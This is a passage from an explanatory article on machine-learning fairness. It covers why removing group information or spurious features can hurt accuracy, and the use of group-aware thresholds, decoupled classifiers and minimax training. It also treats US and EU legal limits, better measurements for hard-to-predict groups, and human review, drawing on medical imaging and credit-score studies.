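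These small losses are consistent with the Gaussian example. The researchers had deliberately made prevalence unequal, which creates a separate gap when a model can infer the group, and removing that gap can reduce performance only slightly. Where overlap does cause part of the gap, the easier group loses performance, and an AUC for the whole population can fail to show it. Parikh and colleagues warn that same-label independence may equalize performance by lowering it for the group the model serves better.

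Matching the distributions among positives can also hide medically important differences. If one group's patients reach hospital with more advanced disease, matching gives severe cases in that group the same representation as milder cases in the other. Doctors who used the representation to judge severity would misjudge it for at least one group.

Re-sampling leaves the class-conditional distributions unchanged, so it can neither create nor destroy same-label independence. This is a clear advantage over full independence. Parikh and colleagues confirmed this advantage by training models on data with equal prevalence and testing them on data with increasingly unequal prevalence. The difference between groups in the share flagged grew from 2 to 19 points for models trained for full independence, while the equalised odds gap stayed at 3 to 5 points for models trained for same-label independence.

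None of the methods removed all the group information. In the tabular tasks in the table, new classifiers trained to guess the group after attempted full removal still reached an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58, and in the X-ray tasks 0.62 to 0.64. In an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models and concluded that adversarial methods reduced bias mainly because their loss functions balanced the groups, while much of the sensitive information stayed in the representation. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many of the benefits reported for full independence came from incomplete removal, which may discourage overfitting.

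### Removing a single feature

Deleting a suspect feature can do harm, though it seems safer than transforming all the features. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that this can happen even when the feature has no influence on the label and the other features determine the label completely. With limited data, the model has to extrapolate to patterns absent from its training data.

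Their simplest example has two useful features, z₁ and z₂, and a spurious one, s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

The only training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many combinations of weights fit this case, and the model uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent tends to find in linear models. Without s, the model predicts 2z₁, which gives z₂ a weight of 0. With s, it predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. The true weight on z₂ is 2, so including s helps whenever α is between 0 and 4, and the model is exactly right when α = 2.

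Balanced data don't remove this problem. Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can increase or reduce the error even if the feature and the label are unrelated in both the training and the test data. The effect depends on how the other features vary in directions the training data don't cover.

They tested the effect on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell whether someone was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature recorded whether the person wore earrings. With 1,000 labelled photographs, accuracy changed as follows:

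| People in the photographs | Share | With the earrings feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the feature lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point but raised it for people who did not fit the usual pattern, including the small group with the worst accuracy. Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. A model that used only earrings was more sensitive to changes in them than a model that used both earrings and hair colour.

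The other test used Wikipedia comments that contained one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Chinese". Hiding the terms reduced accuracy in recognising toxic comments from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest difference between terms in the share of toxic comments caught (TPR) fell from 70 to 28 points, and the largest difference in the share of harmless comments cleared fell from 20.5 to 1.8 points. For comments containing "gay", the share of harmless comments cleared rose by 19 points, but the share of toxic comments caught fell by 40 points. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because some comments are toxic only when read with the identity term.

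Khani and Liang found in an experiment on pairs of handwritten digits that the loss of accuracy shrinks with more training data. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings feature to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a second model on these without the feature. The second model's overall accuracy was 83.2%, and it kept almost all the improvement for people with earrings only.

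### When removal can improve accuracy

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* sets out conditions under which removing group information could improve predictions, not just make them more equal. It divides features into those the disease causes and those the group causes, such as skin colour in a photograph of a mole. A dataset is unbiased in the paper's sense if the features the group causes give no further information about the label once the features the disease causes are known.

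A good removal method should remove group information that an ordinary model would have used, and should keep everything that helps to predict the label in practice. An ideal ordinary model uses group information only if it helps on the training data, so the first requirement implies that the training data are biased. The second implies that the data the model is used on after training are unbiased. Both cannot be true if the two datasets have the same distribution, in which case removing group information is either pointless or harmful to accuracy.

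The argument assumes unlimited data and a model that learns exactly the relevant features. Khani and Liang show that real models can be affected by features that add nothing, so removal may occasionally help or hurt for other reasons. The argument does apply to a lasting separability disparity, where one group's classes overlap more both in the training data and among the people the model will serve. In that case, nothing changes between training and use that could make removal worthwhile.

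The researchers tested this in 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, with 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. When training and test data came from the same source, the adversarial method never clearly beat ordinary training for either group. It harmed performance most when the group was hard to predict from the images. The few clues to the group in such images may be so mixed up with signs of disease that removing the clues also removes the signs of disease.

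They then introduced a bias into one group's training data and tested on clean data. Removing group information improved accuracy for that group only when the bias was a presentation disparity, created by altering the group's images, and the images clearly revealed the group. Removal brought little benefit when the bias was a difference in prevalence or labelling. The one success does not show that removal can fix separability gaps, because the alterations were absent from the test images. A group whose disease really is harder to see would still be at a disadvantage in testing.

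Jones and colleagues had already shown that group predictability determines which groups are harmed by wrong labels. They relabelled a random 25% of one group's positives as negative in the training data. In datasets where classifiers predicted the group with an AUC below 0.9, the disease model's accuracy on clean data did not fall significantly for any group. The model could not tell the groups apart, so it applied one rule to everybody, and the correct labels outweighed the wrong ones. In chest X-rays, where the group is easy to identify, the model learned a separate, worse rule for the mislabelled group.

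This suggests that hiding the group could protect people from bad labels. In the later experiments, though, the adversarial method mostly failed to do this, perhaps because it also removed signs of disease or left enough group information for the model to use. If more cases had been mislabelled, a shared rule would have spread the damage to both groups, and comparing their error rates would not have revealed it.

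### A retinal model that no method could repair

Alloula, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model*, tried to close naturally occurring performance gaps between groups. They trained a network to detect high blood pressure in 80,966 photographs of the retina from UK Biobank, a large medical database. The AUC was 0.71 overall but 0.55 in the worst age group and 0.64 at the worst assessment centre.

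The gap between centres was surprising because they all used the same type of scanner, followed the same procedures and contributed a similar number of images. The worst centre's prevalence was within the range of the others, and differences in age, sex and image quality did not explain its low AUC either. Re-sampling had little to correct and raised the worst centre's AUC only from 0.642 to 0.645.

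The researchers tried eight methods on each gap. These are the AUCs for the worst group, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | Worst age group | Worst centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Re-sampling | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Adversary that removes group information | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Separating group features from disease features | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Separate final layer for each group | 0.60 | 0.65 |
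| Averaging network weights during training | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The two methods that remove or separate out group information lowered the worst group's AUC in both cases. A separate final layer for each age group, which uses group information instead of hiding it, gave the largest improvement, but the lowest precision in any age group fell from 72% to 70%. For the worst centre, no method improved AUC by more than about 0.01, roughly the variation between training runs.

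Alloula and colleagues suggest that performance at this centre may already be as good as the images allow. That would fit a separability disparity, but the evidence is mixed. The gap between centres was 3 points larger on new images than on the training images, so learning may also be part of the problem. The network also represented images from this centre differently from the rest, for unknown reasons. Learning curves for each centre would help show how much of the gap more data could remove.

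### When to drop a feature

Dropping a feature is right when its link to the label is spurious or will not last. One example is the chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In the X-rays that He and colleagues studied, 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A classifier that relies on tubes will do well on such data, but it may miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Hiding the tubes may therefore be the right choice even if it lowers accuracy on the hospital's old images.

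The advantage from the planted columns in Variant V of the Bank Account Fraud data disappears in the test months. In Variant III the advantage continues, so dropping similar columns there would narrow the planted gap only by letting more fraud through. The same is true of a suspicious e-mail address if it remains a better sign of fraud among older applicants than among younger ones. Without it, the bank would detect less fraud among older applicants and learn nothing more about younger ones.

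Past data alone often can't show whether a link will last. A bank can hold back its most recent months, train models with and without the feature on the earlier ones, and compare each group's FPR and FNR on the held-back months. A hospital can do the same with patients doctors have not yet treated. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning* points out that unbiased data are rare, and that anyone with plenty could simply train on them. But testing needs far fewer cases than training, so a small, carefully collected sample may be enough to show whether dropping the feature helps.

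## Group-aware models and better measurements

Hiding people's groups from a model removes information. Developers can instead give the model more information, either each person's group or new measurements of each person. Knowing the group helps when the classes lie in different parts of the feature space for different groups. If the classes overlap more in one group than in another, reducing that difference requires new measurements.

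### One blood marker, two thresholds

In invented units, the blood marker that runs higher in one sex averages 0 in healthy women, 2 in sick women and healthy men, and 4 in sick men. The standard deviation is 1 in all four groups. There are equal numbers of women and men, and half of each sex is sick.

The best rule for a model that doesn't know a patient's sex is a threshold of 2. A reading of 2 is typical of both sick women and healthy men, so the rule misses half of the sick women and flags half of the healthy men.

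| Rule | FPR, women | FNR, women | FPR, men | FNR, men | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold of 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 50% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Shared threshold of 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.1% | 29.0% |
| Thresholds of 1 for women and 3 for men | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

At the shared threshold of 2, both sexes have an overall error rate of 26.1%, so an audit of accuracy alone would find no gap. Giving women more weight in training moves the shared threshold towards 1, which lowers their error rate but raises men's. Separate thresholds reduce the error rate of both sexes to 15.9% and satisfy equalised odds, with no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The model misclassifies healthy women and sick men more often than it did with the shared threshold, but it misclassifies sick women and healthy men far less often.

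Logistic regression can learn this rule with only one extra coefficient for sex, because the log-odds of disease are 2x − 2 for women and 2x − 6 for men.

In the Gaussian example, where the groups differ in overlap instead, knowing the group leaves the error rates at 30.9% and 6.7%.

### A separate model for each group

Adding a column for the group lets a linear model shift its threshold, but every other feature keeps the same weight for everyone. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) give an extreme example of why this may not be enough in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*. When one feature is above zero, the label is always positive in the majority and negative in the minority. The most accurate linear model without the group column gets the whole majority right and the whole minority wrong. Even with the column, no linear model can be right more than half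 the time in both groups, whereas a separate linear model for each group makes no mistakes.

The researchers call the largest possible loss from sharing a model the cost of coupling. They prove that it is at least 25 percentage points of error for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size, even when the model receives the group as an input. A decision tree of unlimited size can learn a separate rule for each group. In the proof for linear classifiers, the label depends on whether two yes-or-no features match, and one of those features is the group. The four combinations of these features are equally common, and any linear rule gets at least one of them wrong. This is a worst case, and real groups usually have more in common.

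Their method, decoupling, trains several classifiers for each group, each of which flags a different number of people. It then picks one classifier per group so that the combination minimises a joint loss, such as the overall error plus a penalty on differences between groups. The search is manageable because of two identities. If e is a group's error rate, f the share flagged and p the prevalence, then, as shares of the whole group,

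false positives = (e + f − p) / 2

false negatives = (e + p − f) / 2

For a given f, the most accurate classifier makes the fewest mistakes of both kinds. The method therefore needs only one candidate for each value of f, as long as extra errors never reduce the joint loss at that f.

Training a separate model for each group, or decoupling, leaves each model with less data to learn from. Dwork and colleagues compensate by adding cases from the other groups at a reduced weight, which they choose by testing on held-out data. They tried the method on 47 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature as the protected attribute. Decoupling reduced the loss on many of them. Without the added cases, however, a shared model with group membership as an input did much better than separate models on some datasets.

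### Testing that no group loses

A group-aware model should at least not harm the people whose group it uses. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, turn this into two conditions. Write R_a(h) for the error rate of model h on new people from group a, h_a for the model assigned to that group, and h₀ for a shared model that ignores groups:

Rationality: R_a(h_a) ≤ R_a(h₀)

Envy-freeness: R_a(h_a) ≤ R_a(h_b) for every other group b

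Separate thresholds for the blood marker meet both. Women have an error rate of 15.9% with their own threshold, 26.1% with the shared one and 42.1% with the men's. Men have the same error rates with their own threshold, the shared one and the women's, respectively.

Meeting the conditions on training data does not guarantee that they hold for new people. Let ε be a group's smallest measured advantage over these alternatives. Ustun and colleagues prove that both conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ if every group has at least this many training cases:

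n = [64 × ln(M) + 4 × ln(2K² / δ)] / ε²

M is the number of models the learner can choose from, and K is the number of groups. With 1,000 possible models, two groups, an advantage of 10 percentage points and a probability of 95%, n is about 46,000. Although the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, it shows why small groups are at risk.

In practice, the researchers split the data by one attribute at a time and test the resulting models on held-out people. The test compares two models using only the people whom exactly one of them classifies correctly. If the results show that some group would do better with another model, the researchers discard that set of models. The test's default conclusion is that there is no harm, so it can easily miss harm to a small group.

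On five datasets covering income, reoffending, sleep apnoea and lung cancer, the main version of the procedure produced no detectable violations in the test data. Training a separate logistic regression for each combination of attributes produced five violations. In the sleep apnoea data, the procedure raised one group's accuracy by 31 percentage points. The accuracy gap between groups still grew on two of the five datasets, because some groups gained more than others.

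Both conditions count all errors equally, which can hide a serious harm. In the Gaussian example with 17% positives, the models with separate thresholds meet both conditions. Compared with a shared threshold, they lower the harder group's error rate from about 17% to 16%, but they miss 86% of its positives instead of 69%.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ustun and colleagues choose among the sets of models that pass by looking at the group with the highest error. Minimax training builds this aim into the model itself:

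minimise over h the largest R_a(h) of any group a

Dwork and colleagues show how this objective relates to an ordinary fairness penalty. With e₁ and e₂ as the two groups' error rates and λ as the weight on equality,

(1 − λ)(e₁ + e₂) + λ|e₁ − e₂| = 2λ × max(e₁, e₂) + (1 − 2λ)(e₁ + e₂)

When λ is 0, only the total error counts, and when it is 1/2, only the worse error rate counts, which is the minimax objective. Above 1/2, the total error has a negative weight, so extra mistakes on the better-served group can improve the result. Dwork and colleagues compare this to a teacher who closes a gap in a class by deliberately teaching the stronger pupils badly.

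In the Gaussian example, the change is abrupt. The harder group's error rate cannot fall below 30.9%, so when the easier group's rate, e₂, is no higher than that, the objective becomes 30.9% + (1 − 2λ) × e₂. Training keeps e₂ at 6.7% when λ is 0.4 but raises it to 30.9% when λ is 0.6.

Minimax training avoids this harm, though it doesn't remove a gap caused by overlap. If the model is group-blind, it can also miss improvements that a group-aware model could make. For the blood marker, the shared threshold of 2 is already the minimax rule among models that don't know the patient's sex, yet separate thresholds would help both sexes.

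### Choosing which subgroups to use

The groups harmed by a model's errors are not always the best groups to use when correcting it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a spurious correlation that was stronger in one protected group than in the other.

In one of their tasks, a network had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The protected attribute was the patient's sex, and the spurious clue was a pacemaker. In the training data, the presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the label in 95% of the images for one sex and 80% for the other, but in the test data it was unrelated to the label. The researchers built similar tasks from handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments, and trained 306 models in total.

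They applied several methods to different sets of subgroups. One was re-sampling and another was group distributionally robust optimisation, a form of worst-group training that gives more weight in each batch to subgroups with a high loss. These are the averages for the two methods:

| Subgroups used in training | Accuracy in the worse-served protected group | Accuracy gap between protected groups |
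|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Protected group | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Protected group and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Spurious clue and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Using the protected groups brought no improvement, and in 10 of 16 experiments it lowered overall performance on the test data. Weighting patients by pacemaker and label weakens the link between pacemakers and disease, which weighting by sex does not do, and this helps the group in which the link had caused the most errors. The improvement in accuracy is clearer than the change in the accuracy gaps, which varied considerably between training runs.

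These weights can change the protected groups' class-conditional distributions because they also depend on the pacemaker. They help because the link is absent from the test data, so they would not remove a difference in overlap that persists there.

Alloula and colleagues recommend choosing subgroups by the likely cause of the errors. They still measure fairness on the protected groups themselves.

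### Using the group in training but not in decisions

Some methods use the protected attribute in a fairness constraint during training but produce a group-blind model. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) call these methods disparate learning processes. They are meant to equalise outcomes without treating anyone differently because of their group.

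Such a model has to rely on other features that reveal the group. If those features identify the group exactly, a flexible model can reconstruct it and in effect apply a separate threshold to each group. If they reveal it only partly, the model favours people who resemble one group, whichever group they belong to.

Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also recorded hair length, which differed between the sexes. A group-blind model trained to select similar shares of men and women used hair length to do so. It rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary model would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom that model would have rejected.

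The researchers also prove that separate thresholds are at least as accurate as any such group-blind model that selects the same share of each group. The thresholds select the people in each group who are most likely to be positive, and any other selection replaces some of them with people who are less likely to be. An organisation can also set the thresholds so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place that an unconstrained model would have given them.

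The side effects can reach beyond a single decision. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) discusses a university admissions example, also by Lipton and colleagues, in which a model of this kind favoured applicants in subfields that more women had chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in fields such as machine learning. A rule meant to help women could therefore disadvantage those who wanted to enter a male-dominated field.

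### Legal limits in the United States and the European Union

American law tightly restricts group-aware decisions in hiring and lending. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore could not use separate thresholds on a hiring test, as in the blood-marker example.

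In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act goes further. Its ban on disparate treatment also rules out using such data to build a credit risk model, according to *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), a study of American credit scores. Outside lending, it is less clear whether methods that use the group only in training are legal. Lipton and colleagues argue that a model that reconstructs the group from other features should be no less suspect than one that receives it directly. A 2025 executive order required federal agencies to give less priority to cases about unequal outcomes but did not lift the statutory bans on unequal treatment.

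EU law also bans less favourable treatment because of race or sex in access to goods and services. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had allowed insurers to charge men and women different premiums. The rules for training and testing models are less strict. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if they apply safeguards and the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud detection. Sex and age are not special categories of data under EU data protection law, so processing them doesn't require this exception.

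### How new features reduce overlap

Better measurements can help without the model knowing anyone's group. Dutta and colleagues prove exactly when a new feature X′ makes a group's classes more separable, as measured by Chernoff information. It does so if and only if

I(X′; Y | X, A = a) > 0

The expression on the left is the conditional mutual information. It is positive when, within group a, X′ contains information about the label that the existing features X do not. A feature copied or calculated from the existing ones adds no such information.

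In their example, an exam score averages 1 for the harder group's negatives and 4 for its positives, with a standard deviation of 1. In the easier group, the averages are 0 and 4. They then add an independent second feature for the harder group that averages 1 for negatives and 2 for positives. For independent features with a standard deviation of 1, the Chernoff information is the sum of the squared differences between the class means, divided by 8. The second feature therefore raises the harder group's value from 9/8 to (9 + 1)/8 = 5/4, still below the easier group's value of 2.

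The new feature also reduces the false positives that result from equalizing the groups' FNRs. The easier group's best rule has an FNR of 2.3%. Matching that rate in the harder group results in an FPR of 15.9% with the exam score alone, but 12.3% with both features.

The Gaussian example shows how much information a large gap may require. Suppose every new feature is independent of the others within each class and separates the harder group's classes by one standard deviation, as the original does. With k such features, the group's error is Φ(−√k / 2):

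| Features for the harder group | Error, harder group | Gap to the easier group's 6.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 24.2 points |
| 2 | 24.0% | 17.3 points |
| 4 | 15.9% | 9.2 points |
| 9 | 6.7% | 0 points |

The second feature removes more than a quarter of the gap, but closing the gap takes nine features. A second feature helps less when its noise is correlated with the first's. If the correlation is 0.5 within each class, the error falls only to 28.2%. Collecting the second feature for everyone also benefits the easier group. If it separates that group's classes by one standard deviation too, the gap is about 18 points instead of 17.

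### Finding where information is missing

Before paying for new measurements, an organisation needs to know whose records lack information. Chen and colleagues divide people into clusters and compare the demographic groups' error rates within each cluster. A large gap in one cluster suggests that its members differ in some way the features don't capture.

In the American census records, 12% of people had executive or managerial jobs. Among high earners in these jobs, the model missed 41% of the women and 16% of the men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' salaries better for men, and that a finer classification of managerial jobs could help.

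The researchers used software to find 50 topics in doctors' notes on the intensive-care patients and compared error rates by topic. Error rates varied widely between ethnic groups among cancer patients and ranged from 5% to 20% among heart patients. A hospital could therefore look first for measurements that help predict deaths from these diseases.

Clusters only show where to look, so checking each group's ROC curve within the cluster is also useful. Chen and colleagues advise estimating the value of a new variable before collecting it on a large scale.

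### Noisier credit scores for under-served borrowers

Blattner and Nelson studied a separability disparity that affects who can buy a home. They linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymous American consumers from 2009 to 2017 with data on property, lenders and personal characteristics. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. They compared its performance for minority and non-minority applicants, and for the lowest-income quarter of applicants and the rest. Both classifications were estimates, with minority status inferred from names and addresses.

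Lenders never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage. Leaving them out could distort the comparison, so Blattner and Nelson looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years. Among approved borrowers, falling behind on other debts was closely related to mortgage default.

The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants. The gaps were almost the same when the samples compared were of equal size.

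The researchers then tested whether a better model could close the gap in accuracy between groups. They trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 features from credit reports. Neither training a separate model for each group nor re-weighting the groups reduced the gap much. This is strong real-world evidence that neither group-aware models nor re-sampling can make up for less informative features.

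About half of the gap came from differences in credit files. Under-served applicants more often had past defaults, short histories, few loans or little variety in their accounts, which make future defaults harder to predict. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no record of default. Some of them may have borrowed from lenders who don't report missed payments, and others may have faced less predictable financial shocks.

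To estimate the consequences, Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender who sees a noisy credit score along with other information. To learn how borrowers at the margin of approval behave, they used the increase in bank lending that occurs just before regulators examine banks' service to local communities. They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. In simulations, making the scores equally precise for both groups roughly halved the differences in approval rates and in how efficiently lenders chose borrowers. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people who had been rejected even though lending to them would have made economic sense.

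These simulations hold the rest of the mortgage market constant, so they show how much the noise matters, not what a particular reform would achieve. They may understate the problem over time, because people who are refused credit build up less history, which keeps their later scores noisy.

Lenders can look for the missing information outside credit files, for example in rent payments or bank account transactions. Under Dutta and colleagues' condition, such data help only if they predict default beyond what the credit file already shows. To demonstrate this, the harder group's ROC curve must rise. A rise in approvals is not enough, because lowering the threshold also increases approvals.

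### Passing uncertain cases to a person

An organisation can limit extra data collection to uncertain cases if it uses the model for the clear cases and passes the rest to a person. Dutta and colleagues count this human review as a form of data collection, and give the examples of a doctor who examines a patient more carefully and an employer who reviews an application before the software rejects it.

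In the Gaussian example, suppose the model makes no decision for anyone whose probability of being positive is between 25% and 75%. This excludes 67% of the harder group and 10% of the easier one. The model still gets about 17% of its remaining decisions wrong in the harder group, compared with 3% in the easier group.

The benefit depends on what the reviewer can find out. A reviewer who sees only x cannot bring the harder group's overall error below 30.9%. If the reviewer obtains a second, equally informative measurement, the error falls to 24.3%, almost as low as the 24.0% achieved by measuring everyone in the group twice.

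Review mainly burdens the harder group, whose members wait longer and answer more questions. Dutta and colleagues reply that people who apply for a job or seek treatment often want the chance to provide more information, and that an organisation can offer this chance to every group. This defence is weaker when the review only delays a decision, so an organisation should check that reviewers make fewer mistakes than the model on the cases they receive.
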